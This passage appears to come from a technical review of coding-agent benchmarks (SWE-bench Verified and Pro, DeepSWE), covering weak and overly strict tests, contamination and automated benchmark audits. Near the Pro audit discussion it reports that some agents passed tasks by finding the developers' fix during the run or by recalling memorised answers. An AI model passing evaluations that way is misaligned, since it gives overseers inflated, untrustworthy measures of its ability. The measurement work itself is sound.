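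3. If the test fails on both, let the model repair it, up to twice.
4. Run the test 20 times on each patch. Keep it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found that 260 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, mistakenly cite this figure as the share of patches that are incorrect. To find out how many of the differences were errors, Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand.

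| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly right | 4 | 5.2% |
| Undecidable | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. If a user turned off automatic evaluation, creating a point with real coordinates crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the crash, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which the reference solution still rejects. GenProg's patches often worked similarly, removing a feature that misbehaved. Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and another 6 fixed only part of the problem.

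The undecidable patches differ from the reference solution in ways the issue doesn't address. In matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure's canvas attribute can't be saved, and the user asked only for saving to work. The agent's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, a common way to handle this, while the reference solution keeps it accessible.

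Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches and added 23 that had failed the full developer tests but that PatchDiff hadn't flagged. They estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points. This estimate counts every undecidable patch as right. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. A larger sample would reduce the random error but wouldn't narrow this gap, because in two thirds of the sampled cases the issue and the repository don't show whether the patch is right.

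### Adding tests to the benchmark

Differential tests can show that a particular patch is wrong, but the next agent will submit different patches. *UTBoost*, the project behind the seaborn example, therefore aimed to produce tests that could stay in the benchmark. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where to add new tests to a project, narrowing the search from file to function to line, and then write them. Whenever the reference solution and an agent's patch got different results, two of the researchers read the patches and tests to decide whether the original tests were at fault.

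They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had passed. These totals combine Verified with Lite, a separate 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Verified accounts for 26 of the tasks and 169 of the patches. The new tests caught 92 of those 169 patches, and a repaired version of the script that reads the test log caught 79; both caught two of them. The leading agent's score on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the runner-up.

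These corrections are small, partly because the method could count a gap in the tests only if an agent had already submitted a wrong patch that passed because of it. Li and colleagues object that the measured quality of the tests therefore depends on which agents are available. In a later comparison that supports their objection, researchers applied the *UTBoost* tests, which had been selected for catching earlier agents' errors, to 11,041 passing patches from 30 newer agents. The tests caught few of the newer agents' errors, rejecting only 105 patches across 10 tasks.

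### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

That comparison comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a follow-up led by the same first author and presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. SWE-ABS generates wrong patches and writes tests that reject them, without looking at any agent's patch. It uses GPT-5 for most of the work, at about $2.50 per task.

Four steps aim for coverage of the code around the fix:

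1. **Write.** The model receives the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, and writes more tests for unusual cases.
2. **Loosen.** The model checks its own tests for details peculiar to the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message or an order that the issue doesn't require. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, one of its tests initially required a complete error sentence. The revised test required only a few key words and the names of the relevant columns.
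3. **Slice.** A program finds the lines that matter to the fix. Starting from the changed lines, it collects the lines that set values they use and the lines that use values they set, then repeats this for the lines it has just found. It stays within the same function or class. Programmers call the result a slice.
4. **Cover.** A coverage tool lists the lines in the slice that no test runs, and the model writes tests that run them.

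Three more steps use mutants:

5. **Mutate.** The model writes up to two mutants of the reference solution. Each must pass the original tests and still be wrong in a way that relates to the issue.
6. **Vote.** Three language models judge whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference solution, and the majority decides. On 100 randomly chosen mutants, this agreed with human judgment on equivalence 98% of the time.
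7. **Adjust.** If a mutant that isn't equivalent passes the tests so far, the model writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference solution passes. If an equivalent mutant fails, a test must be too strict, and the model loosens it.

One such mutant comes from another Astropy task, in which the issue asked for a file reader to ignore capitalisation, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The existing tests tried only the first two spellings, so the mutant passed. A mechanical mutation tool would be unlikely to produce this mutant, but a hurried programmer might well write it. Model-written mutants may therefore resemble agents' mistakes more closely than mutants made by swapping operators do.

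### What the new tests rejected

Yu, Cao and colleagues used new tests to regrade the passing patches of the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard as of December 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers call these tasks "strengthened".

The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The new leader, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 65.40%. Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. All 30 agents changed rank, a result emphasised in the project's ICML slides, but even small changes in score could reorder them because their original scores lay within 8.4 points of one another and each task is worth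 only 0.2 points. The new scores span 12.8 points. Fewer false acceptances should widen the spread, but so would new errors that affected some agents more than others.

Since GPT-5 wrote the tests, they might favour agents that run on GPT-5. The three agents listed with that model lost an average of 13.9 points, compared with 14.56 for all 30, so any advantage looks small.

The researchers also regraded 29 models that all worked in the same simple setup, with only a command line. We can use their scores to check whether a grader's false acceptance rate depends on the agent. If the strengthened tests always give the right verdict, the original tests' false acceptance rate is the drop in a model's score divided by the share of tasks it fails under the strengthened tests. For Claude 4.5 Opus, this is 16.4/42.0, or 39%.

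| Model | Original score | Score with new tests | Share of its wrong work that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 44.6% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 3% |

The new tests are sometimes wrong too, so the last column is only approximate. But those errors alone are unlikely to explain a roughly fifteenfold difference. Correcting Claude 4.5 Opus's score with GPT-4o's rate, for example, would leave most of the inflation.

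Harder benchmarks can also have weak tests. The method strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%) from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark in four programming languages. The researchers chose the 150 from tasks that at least one agent had passed, so this share isn't directly comparable with the 50.2% for all of Verified.

### Coverage against mutation

To find out which part of the method mattered, Yu, Cao and colleagues compared the results with and without the later steps.

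| Tests used | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model-written tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| With coverage | 198 | 11.30 |
| With coverage and mutation | 251 | 14.56 |

Filling the gaps in coverage strengthened 8 more tasks, and adding mutation strengthened another 53. This agrees with the older research on coverage, but these faults are real ones made by agents, and they went undetected by tests that people had relied on for more than a year.

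Wang and colleagues got a similar result with CoverUp, a tool that uses a language model to write tests that raise coverage. It produced tests for 40 of 133 patches, and none of those tests distinguished a patch from the reference solution. PatchDiff, which looks for differences directly, distinguished 56 of the same 133 patches from the reference.

The comparison in the table isn't quite fair to coverage, though. The initial tests already targeted unusual cases, so they had probably run most of the relevant lines before the coverage step began. Nobody tried mutation without the coverage step either, so some of the 53 tasks might have needed both. The largest gain came before either technique, from showing a capable model the reference solution and asking for more tests. That strengthened 190 tasks, about three quarters of the final number. A benchmark team with little time could get most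 of the benefit from this step alone, provided someone checks whether the tests are fair.

### An integer for a password

Yu, Cao and colleagues introduce their paper with a Django task, django-10973. Django can open a command-line client for the PostgreSQL database. The issue asked the developers to rewrite this feature to use Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in the `PGPASSWORD` environment variable. Environment variables have to be strings, so the reference solution converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test used the password "secret", which is already a string.

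Twenty-five of the agents' patches forwarded the password without converting it, and all of them passed the original test. SWE-ABS added a test with an integer as the password, and all 25 failed it.

These patches are not clearly wrong. If someone types a password of digits into a settings file without quotation marks, Python reads it as an integer, and an agent's version of the client would then fail where the developers' version works. That is a good reason to prefer the developers' version. But the issue, as summarised in the paper, covers only strings, and a maintainer could reasonably say that passwords should be strings and that anything else should raise an error. SWE-ABS classifies the patch as a type mismatch and counts it as an error, but it would fit comfortably among the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't decide on.

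Other rejections are much harder to dispute. In Django's administration site, the "Save as new" button creates a copy of a record. According to the issue, the button should therefore depend on permission to add records, not on permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions, so a user who could add records but not change them still didn't see the button. The original tests didn't include such a user. The new test rejects the patch because it requires permission to change records, which contradicts the issue.

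A single debatable test can affect nearly every agent, as the password test shows. The 2,184 rejections come from only 251 tasks, an average of almost 9 per task, so the total depends on a few hundred decisions about what a task requires rather than on thousands of independent findings.

### The tests that were too strict

Before reporting their main results, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, the tests required something peculiar to the reference solution, despite the two steps meant to prevent this. (The mutation stage also strengthened 53 tasks, but the two counts measure different things.)

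One of the 53 came from pytest, a testing tool. When Python ran with a strict setting, pytest crashed while displaying certain binary values. The developers fixed this by formatting the values with a safe display function, and they limited the output to 42 characters. The function's default limit is 240, and the issue didn't specify a length. The generated tests required output of at most 42 characters, so a patch that fixed the crash but kept the default could fail.

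The researchers corrected the tests in all 53 tasks, and the figure of 2,184 rejections comes from the corrected version. They call 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, the method's "false-negative rate", meaning its rate of false rejection. This is a share of tasks and, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, doesn't measure how many valid patches the tests reject. One overly strict test might reject every valid patch for its task or none, depending on what agents submit.

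Leaving out the 53 tasks gives a more cautious count of 1,683 rejected patches in 206 tasks. That is 15.2% of the original 11,041 passing patches, and the true share is slightly higher because the 11,041 still includes patches for the tasks left out. So most of the rejections don't depend on the test suites that people had to repair.

Subtracting one set of figures from the other shows that the repaired suites still rejected 501 patches in 45 tasks, or about 11 per strengthened task, compared with about 8 in the other 206. These tasks may leave more room for mistakes, or the repairs may not have gone far enough.

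The researchers separately examined 100 rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the rest to mismatched types or mishandled edge cases in the preprint, and the slides give slightly different proportions. The categories describe the errors well, but all except "other" are kinds of error, and none is for valid patches that the tests rejected by mistake. The sample therefore gives no false rejection rate, and the researchers counted cases like the integer password as errors from the start.

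### What the reference solution decides

SWE-ABS (2026) uses the reference solution at every stage. The reference solution must pass each new test, mutants count as wrong because they differ from it, and the three voting models compare each mutant with it. In its comparison with SWE-ABS, *TestJack* objects that the expected behaviour then comes from the reference solution and not from the task statement. Tests built this way can penalise choices that the task statement left open, such as the wording of an error.

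The method has some protection against this. The voting models are instructed to treat a changed parameter as irrelevant if the issue doesn't specify its value, explicitly or implicitly. But the last step loosens a test only when an *equivalent* mutant fails it. This can catch tests that depend on implementation details, but not tests that forbid a different, equally acceptable behaviour, because a patch with that behaviour isn't equivalent. In the matplotlib task, a mutant that left the canvas empty after loading would count as a wrong fix, and the model would write a test to reject it.

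Like the original tests, the new ones can't require anything the reference solution lacks, so they would accept an agent's patch with the same omissions.

STING, a tool built by Li and colleagues, applies more checks to new tests. It makes mutants with 32 mechanical editing rules and a language model. A generated test must pass on the reference solution, fail on at least one mutant that passed the original tests, and remain valid when the code is rewritten without changing its behaviour. At least one mutant passed the original tests in 77% of Verified's tasks, but STING produced acceptable new tests for only 211 of the 500. With these, the top ten agents' scores fell by between 4.2% and 9.0%. The top ten in the SWE-ABS study lost between 10.8 and 17.2 percentage points. The two groups may not have regraded the same agents, and STING may have missed errors that SWE-ABS found. Still, the gap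 is wide enough that 19.78% shouldn't be taken as a settled rate of false acceptance.

The value of the new tests depends on how many of their 2,184 rejections are mistakes. If 10% are, the tests removed about 1,966 wrong patches and 218 correct ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for a benchmark. If half are, the tests replaced 1,092 false acceptances with 1,092 false rejections. The scores would then be lower but no more accurate, and agents whose patches happened to resemble the developers' would move up the leaderboard.

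PatchDiff's sample gives a rough range for the share of rejections that are mistaken. If a set of tests rejected all 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution, at least 4 of those rejections (5%) would be mistakes. The number would rise to 55 (71%) if all 51 undecidable patches were acceptable to the people who reported the bugs. SWE-ABS is designed to avoid rejecting patches for harmless differences, so its own rate is probably well below 71%. But the break-even point of 50% lies within the range, and the bug reports lack the information needed to narrow it.

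## SWE-bench Verified and Pro: right fixes that fail

To find false rejections, which mutation testing can't detect, someone has to compare the tests with the statement the agent received. This comparison, called specification checking, also shows which parts of the statement no test covers.

### How to check a specification

The checker needs the task statement, the tests and the reference solution, and goes through five steps:

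1. Split the statement into requirements, each small enough for one test to check.
2. List everything the tests demand of a submission. Besides behaviour, this includes any names they import, wording they compare and order they expect.
3. Match the two lists. Beside each requirement, write the test that would fail without it. Beside each demand, write the sentence in the statement, or the convention in the codebase, that would lead a developer to meet it.
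4. Mark the gaps. A requirement with no test can cause false acceptance, and a demand with no source can cause false rejection.
5. Decide which gaps matter.

The last step needs a rule because no statement spells out everything. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) imagine giving five competent developers only the statement and ask whether most of them would produce work that the tests accept. They don't count vagueness as a flaw if any developer in the field would fill the gap the same way. Difficulty isn't a flaw either, as long as readers can tell what the task is.

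OpenAI published two examples from SWE-bench Verified that show what the matching step can find. The first, pylint-4551, comes from a tool that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give the type a value should have. For an argument declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted to see "something like `a : String`" in the diagram. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. That name does not appear in the statement, and a developer could easily solve the problem without creating such a function.

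If the function is missing, Python stops with an error while loading the test file and none of the file's tests run, so a patch that draws diagrams correctly gets the same result as one that does nothing.

The second example, sympy-18199, concerns the function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then 0 is one of the answers, but a user reported that the function left it out. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also closed two other issues. According to its release note, the function now supports composite moduli, meaning values of p that are products of smaller numbers. The benchmark took its problem statement from the user's issue but its tests from the whole pull request. OpenAI found that models often made the repair described in the statement and then failed the tests for the other two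 issues.

| What a submission needs | In the statement? | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| pylint: show an argument's type in the diagram | Yes | Yes |
| pylint: define a function called `get_annotation` | No | Yes |
| SymPy: return 0 when p divides a | Yes | Yes |
| SymPy: fix the problems in the other two issues | No | Yes |

A benchmark's makers can close these gaps by changing either the statement or the tests. For pylint, they could give the agent the function's name or replace the import with a test that runs pyreverse and checks the diagram. The new test would take more work to write but would accept any design. For SymPy, they could add the other two issues to the statement or delete the tests for them, which would make the task easier.

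### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Both tasks had already passed a simpler specification check. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers rate 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks on whether the statement was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task on a scale from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one of them. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague statements and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, including some with other problems. Of the roughly 540 that remained, 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

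OpenAI expected this strict rule to discard some good tasks, but it also let bad ones through. Perhaps an overall rating was too coarse, since reviewers could give one without accounting for every import and expected value.

In the February 2026 audit that produced the two examples, OpenAI looked only at the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem that one of them reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

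| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551 | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour the statement doesn't ask for, as in sympy-18199 | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed. If the engineers were right about the tasks they flagged, the audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. The other 362 may include more, because o3 could sometimes have passed an unfair test by guessing or having memorized what it required.

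The audit is also poor evidence about tests that accept wrong fixes. Such tests are easy to pass, so tasks with them would mostly be among those OpenAI left out. A web article, *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, says the flawed tests mean that "correct fixes get rejected and wrong fixes pass", but only the claim about correct fixes comes from the audit. The studies that found wrong fixes passing on Verified started from patches that had passed the tests.

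OpenAI's vocabulary may have added to the confusion. OpenAI called tests like SymPy's "too wide", meaning they covered too much. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues use "too broad" for nearly the opposite problem, tests that accept obviously wrong work. OpenAI has since renamed its category "underspecified prompts".

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. An agent scoring close to 83.6% would have to be solving nearly all the other tasks or passing some of the flawed ones.

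### Passing from memory

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 unfair tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, where the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task statement doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django added the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew this from Django's release notes.

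Contamination occurs when a model sees a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. It can help a model on any task, but a model can still solve a fair task it has never seen. When the tests require an arbitrary name, the model has to remember or guess it. Such tests wrongly reject correct fixes from most agents, which gives an advantage to agents that remember the developers' fix.

If two agents each solved 95% of the 418 tasks not known to be flawed, and one also remembered enough to pass half of the 82 flawed ones, that agent would score 87.6% and the other 79.4%. Yet both would be equally good at repairing code from a description. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 passed are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. An effect of that size could account for the improvement, but this doesn't prove that it came from memory, because some of those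 passes may have been good guesses and earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

The passing grade in django-14725 may be correct, since a patch that adds the parameter Django's developers chose may well be a good one. But the pass is weak evidence that the model can solve a problem from its description, which is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

A pass on a task with impossible demands is a sign of contamination, and a stronger one when the required detail is harder to guess. OpenAI thinks some models might come up with `get_annotation` unaided, but hardly any would produce the exact warning in the scikit-learn task by chance.

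To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) on every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's statement, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer.

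All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given only the ID of one Django task, Gemini wrote the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a code comment from an Astropy task word for word. Given one line of a statement, GPT-5.2 produced the new condition in the gold patch, including a check on the password that the line didn't mention. These cases show that the models had seen the tasks before, but not how many of their passes depended on that exposure. A model might recite a fix when pressed but not use it while working, or might remember a parameter's name without being able to recite the fix.

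OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about Pro in the same way, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs' description of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists contamination among the problems it was built to address and criticises other benchmarks for removing ambiguous or underspecified issues. Pro instead adds a list of requirements to the issue statement, including details of the reference solution that the tests rely on, such as the function's name.

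It didn't work reliably. In July 2026, five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI published an audit of its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

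- **Agents with researchers.** Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, explored each task's codebase, ran tests and studied how models had failed. They looked for conventions in nearby code that would settle an apparent ambiguity. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the statement, tests and gold patch before reading the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

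OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It sorts the flaws into four types, which correspond closely to the gaps that specification checking looks for:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests demand implementation details that the statement doesn't give | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests demand behaviour that the statement omits and a reader couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
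| Low-coverage tests | Tests don't properly check the requested feature | False acceptance |
| Misleading prompt | The statement points to behaviour that the tests reject | False rejection |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt in a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The prompt specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

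The engineers' labels overlapped with the flaw types assigned by the agent review in 74% of cases. This figure concerns the type of flaw, and one task can easily have two. For instance, if a test imports a function that the task statement doesn't mention, the test is too strict and the statement is underspecified. The Decoder's wording, that the two sides "agreed in 74 percent of cases", could be misread to mean that they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a task was broken.

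The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agent review in only 4.1%, or about 30. Both figures may be low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Tests that are too weak let bad work pass, so unlike tests that are too strict, they leave no error message to investigate. SWE-ABS, by contrast, sampled Pro tasks that agents had passed and strengthened the tests for nearly two thirds of them.

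An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks also found many weak tests. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, asked for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply one. In a task from Flipt, a system for switching software features on and off, the developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and fixed it only later. The benchmark uses the earlier version, so its tests reject any patch that implements the operator correctly. Checking that the gold patch passes the tests couldn't catch this, because the gold patch had the same bug. The auditor relied heavily on Claude's reading of the tasks, so the individual examples, which anyone can check, are stronger evidence than the totals. Another auditor, who reviewed the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and reported that the benchmark's maintainers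 hadn't replied.

The other 445 tasks in OpenAI's audit never had the deeper review, so both totals exclude any flaws the filter missed. If the engineers had reviewed some unflagged tasks mixed in with the flagged ones, their verdicts would have shown how many flaws the filter missed and how readily engineers who are looking for flaws find one in any task. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 249 is too low or too high.

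OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on Pro in one index of coding agents, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Still, others can inspect the flaws in particular tasks, and the independent audits found similar ones.

Agents still pass many of the tasks called "broken." OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public set rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of those passes came from the 249 broken ones. Even if agents passed all 69 tasks with low-coverage tests, at least 36 more passes came from broken tasks with a different main flaw. The agent review's figures give a minimum of 26.

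Agents can pass an unfair test by working out a missing detail from the surrounding code, guessing it, remembering it, or finding the developers' fix during the run, as some agents on Pro did. Subtracting 30% from 100% therefore doesn't give a ceiling for scores on Pro. You also can't tell from the pass rate alone which of these an agent did.

### Language models as auditors

A careful human audit is expensive. The February audit needed at least 828 reviews for 138 tasks, not counting any rechecking. Language models can do much of the reading for far less money, and two groups have measured how well they do it.

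*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which gives a model the statement, the reference solution, the grader and a description of the software environment in a single prompt. The model works out what the statement requires, checks the other three against those requirements and merges findings that one repair would resolve. It then reports each flaw with the evidence, the severity and its confidence in the finding.

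The group tested BenchGuard on scientific tasks. One task description in ScienceAgentBench specified the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different one. Another called for drugs written in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but the grader checked for drug names. The benchmark's makers and nine subject experts had missed both errors. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who have written a solution tend to treat their choices as obvious and forget to state them.

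BenchGuard's audits found 12 flaws in ScienceAgentBench that its developers later confirmed, but those 12 can't show what the audits missed. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, gives a fairer test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate flaws. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them, and five models together identified 20.

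The five models also produced 383 findings across the 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues sorted all the findings that didn't match an expert revision and judged 24 to be strong candidates, covering five distinct problems. In one, the reference solution dropped two samples, though the task statement didn't mention doing so. All five models caught this, but the experts had missed it. Even with the false alarms, sorting took less than an hour, and the models cost under $15. BenchGuard leaves code-repair benchmarks to future work.

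Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), the tool built by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, does cover them. It uses Claude Code, an agent that can search files and run commands, to apply the five-developer question to each task. A "major" flaw makes it almost impossible to know what the tests require. A "minor" flaw leaves a gap that a competent developer could fill with some effort, though some would choose another reasonable reading and fail. One version of the audit uses only the task's files, while the other also uses records of agents attempting the task.

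The researchers compared what ABA found with flaws others had identified, and had reviewers check samples of its findings. The table counts only exact matches.

| Auditor | Benchmark | Known flaws found | Findings that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | BIXBench | 13 of 24 | 39% |
| ABA, same model | BIXBench | 15 of 24 | 50% |
| ABA | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 14 of 21 | 58% |
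| ABA, reading agents' attempts | SWE-bench Verified | – | 92% of 25 major findings |

The first three figures in the last column are probably too low, because they count a finding as correct only if it matches an existing list, and those lists are incomplete. The 92% is a better measure because reviewers judged each finding themselves, but it covers only 25 findings and doesn't show how many flaws ABA missed.

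OpenAI's audit gives a rough estimate of how many flawed tasks ABA misses when it reads only the task's files, without looking up the pull requests or searching the web. This version of ABA flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 as having major flaws, but in the whole of Verified it found only 21 tasks with major flaws and another 36 with minor ones. OpenAI's engineers confirmed 82 flawed tasks in just over a quarter of the benchmark. Even if all 57 tasks ABA flagged were among those 82, it would have missed at least 25. Counting only the 21 it flagged as major, it would have missed at least 61.

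Contamination might explain part of the shortfall. An auditor that has memorized the developers' fix could rate a hidden detail as easy to infer, much as a benchmark's own authors do. Nobody has tested this, and a difference in standards could also explain the shortfall.

The share of Pro tasks that count as seriously flawed depends on how much a developer should have to work out. ABA found major flaws in 85 of the 731 tasks (11.6%) and only minor ones in another 142. Together, these 227 tasks make up 31% of the total, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two may not have flagged the same tasks.

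ABA costs about 42 cents per task on Verified, so any benchmark team could afford to run it before publication. People would still have to review what it flags, as OpenAI did with its filter, and check a sample of the rest.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards for benchmarks already in use should publish their audits, including the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Removing the tasks that ABA flagged raised average scores on Verified by 9.9%. Removing any tasks that agents tend to fail raises scores, whether or not those tasks are fair, so the increase doesn't show that the smaller set is better. An auditor that reads failed attempts could be flagging tasks just because they are hard. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked for this and found that on most benchmarks the flagged tasks included some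 the agents had passed. Publishing the reason for each removal would let other developers check each one.

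## DeepSWE: purpose-written tests and checks on each submission

Many of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified and Pro come from grading agents with tests that developers wrote for their own changes. Datacurve, a startup that produces training data for coding models, tried to avoid this with DeepSWE, a benchmark released in May 2026 whose tasks, reference solutions and tests are all new. A month later, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder.

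### How Datacurve wrote the tasks

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects, covering five programming languages. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) explains that the task writers are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects. They know what a realistic change looks like and whether the project could merge it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, the task writers never submit their solutions to the projects, so a model is less likely to have been trained on them.

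The agent gets a shorter statement than in SWE-bench Pro and has to write much more code. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives these averages:

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task statement | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
| Lines added by the reference solution | 120 | 668 |
| Files changed by the reference solution | 5 | 7 |

According to Datacurve's documentation, *DeepSWE*, the tests accept any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever its internal names or structure. For example, if a task statement asks for a function that can run both ordinary callbacks and asynchronous ones, which finish later, the tests would call the function with each kind and check the outcome, without importing any private helper. A test like the one in pylint-4551, which imports `get_annotation`, would break this rule. DeepSWE also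 has far more tests per task than SWE-bench. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an unofficial guide, counts 5,133 hidden tests, with a median of 38 per task, while the median SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test.

Datacurve compared its tests with those of SWE-bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem.

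| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed the patch, judge called it wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests failed the patch, judge called it right | 24% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat calls these figures error rates and reports a 32% error rate for SWE-bench Pro, which is roughly the sum of the two figures. They are therefore probably shares of all runs, not the false acceptance and false rejection rates defined earlier. According to the write-up of Shi's talk, Datacurve's later technical report describes the results as disagreement between the tests and the judge. This description is better because nobody established which of the two was right. A model reading a long patch can easily miss the same rare case as the test author.

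Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, checked DeepSWE's tests without using a judge. They deleted one block of changes at a time from each reference solution and graded what was left, which is mutation testing with larger deletions than usual. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions got full marks. They still consider DeepSWE's tests the strongest of the official graders they examined.

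Some of the 36 may be harmless, since the deleted block could have been unimportant. When the researchers deleted single lines instead, a shortened solution got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was only a comment or documentation. The check also tries only deletions, so it can't show whether the tests accept code that is present but wrong.

### What counts as a witness

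*TestJack* (October 2026) looks for such code in the patches agents actually submitted. For each submission that passed, it tries to write a new test that the submission fails.

The method assumes that three sets of behaviour are nested. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the official tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the task statement requires, and B(G) the behaviour that the reference solution shows. Then

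B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

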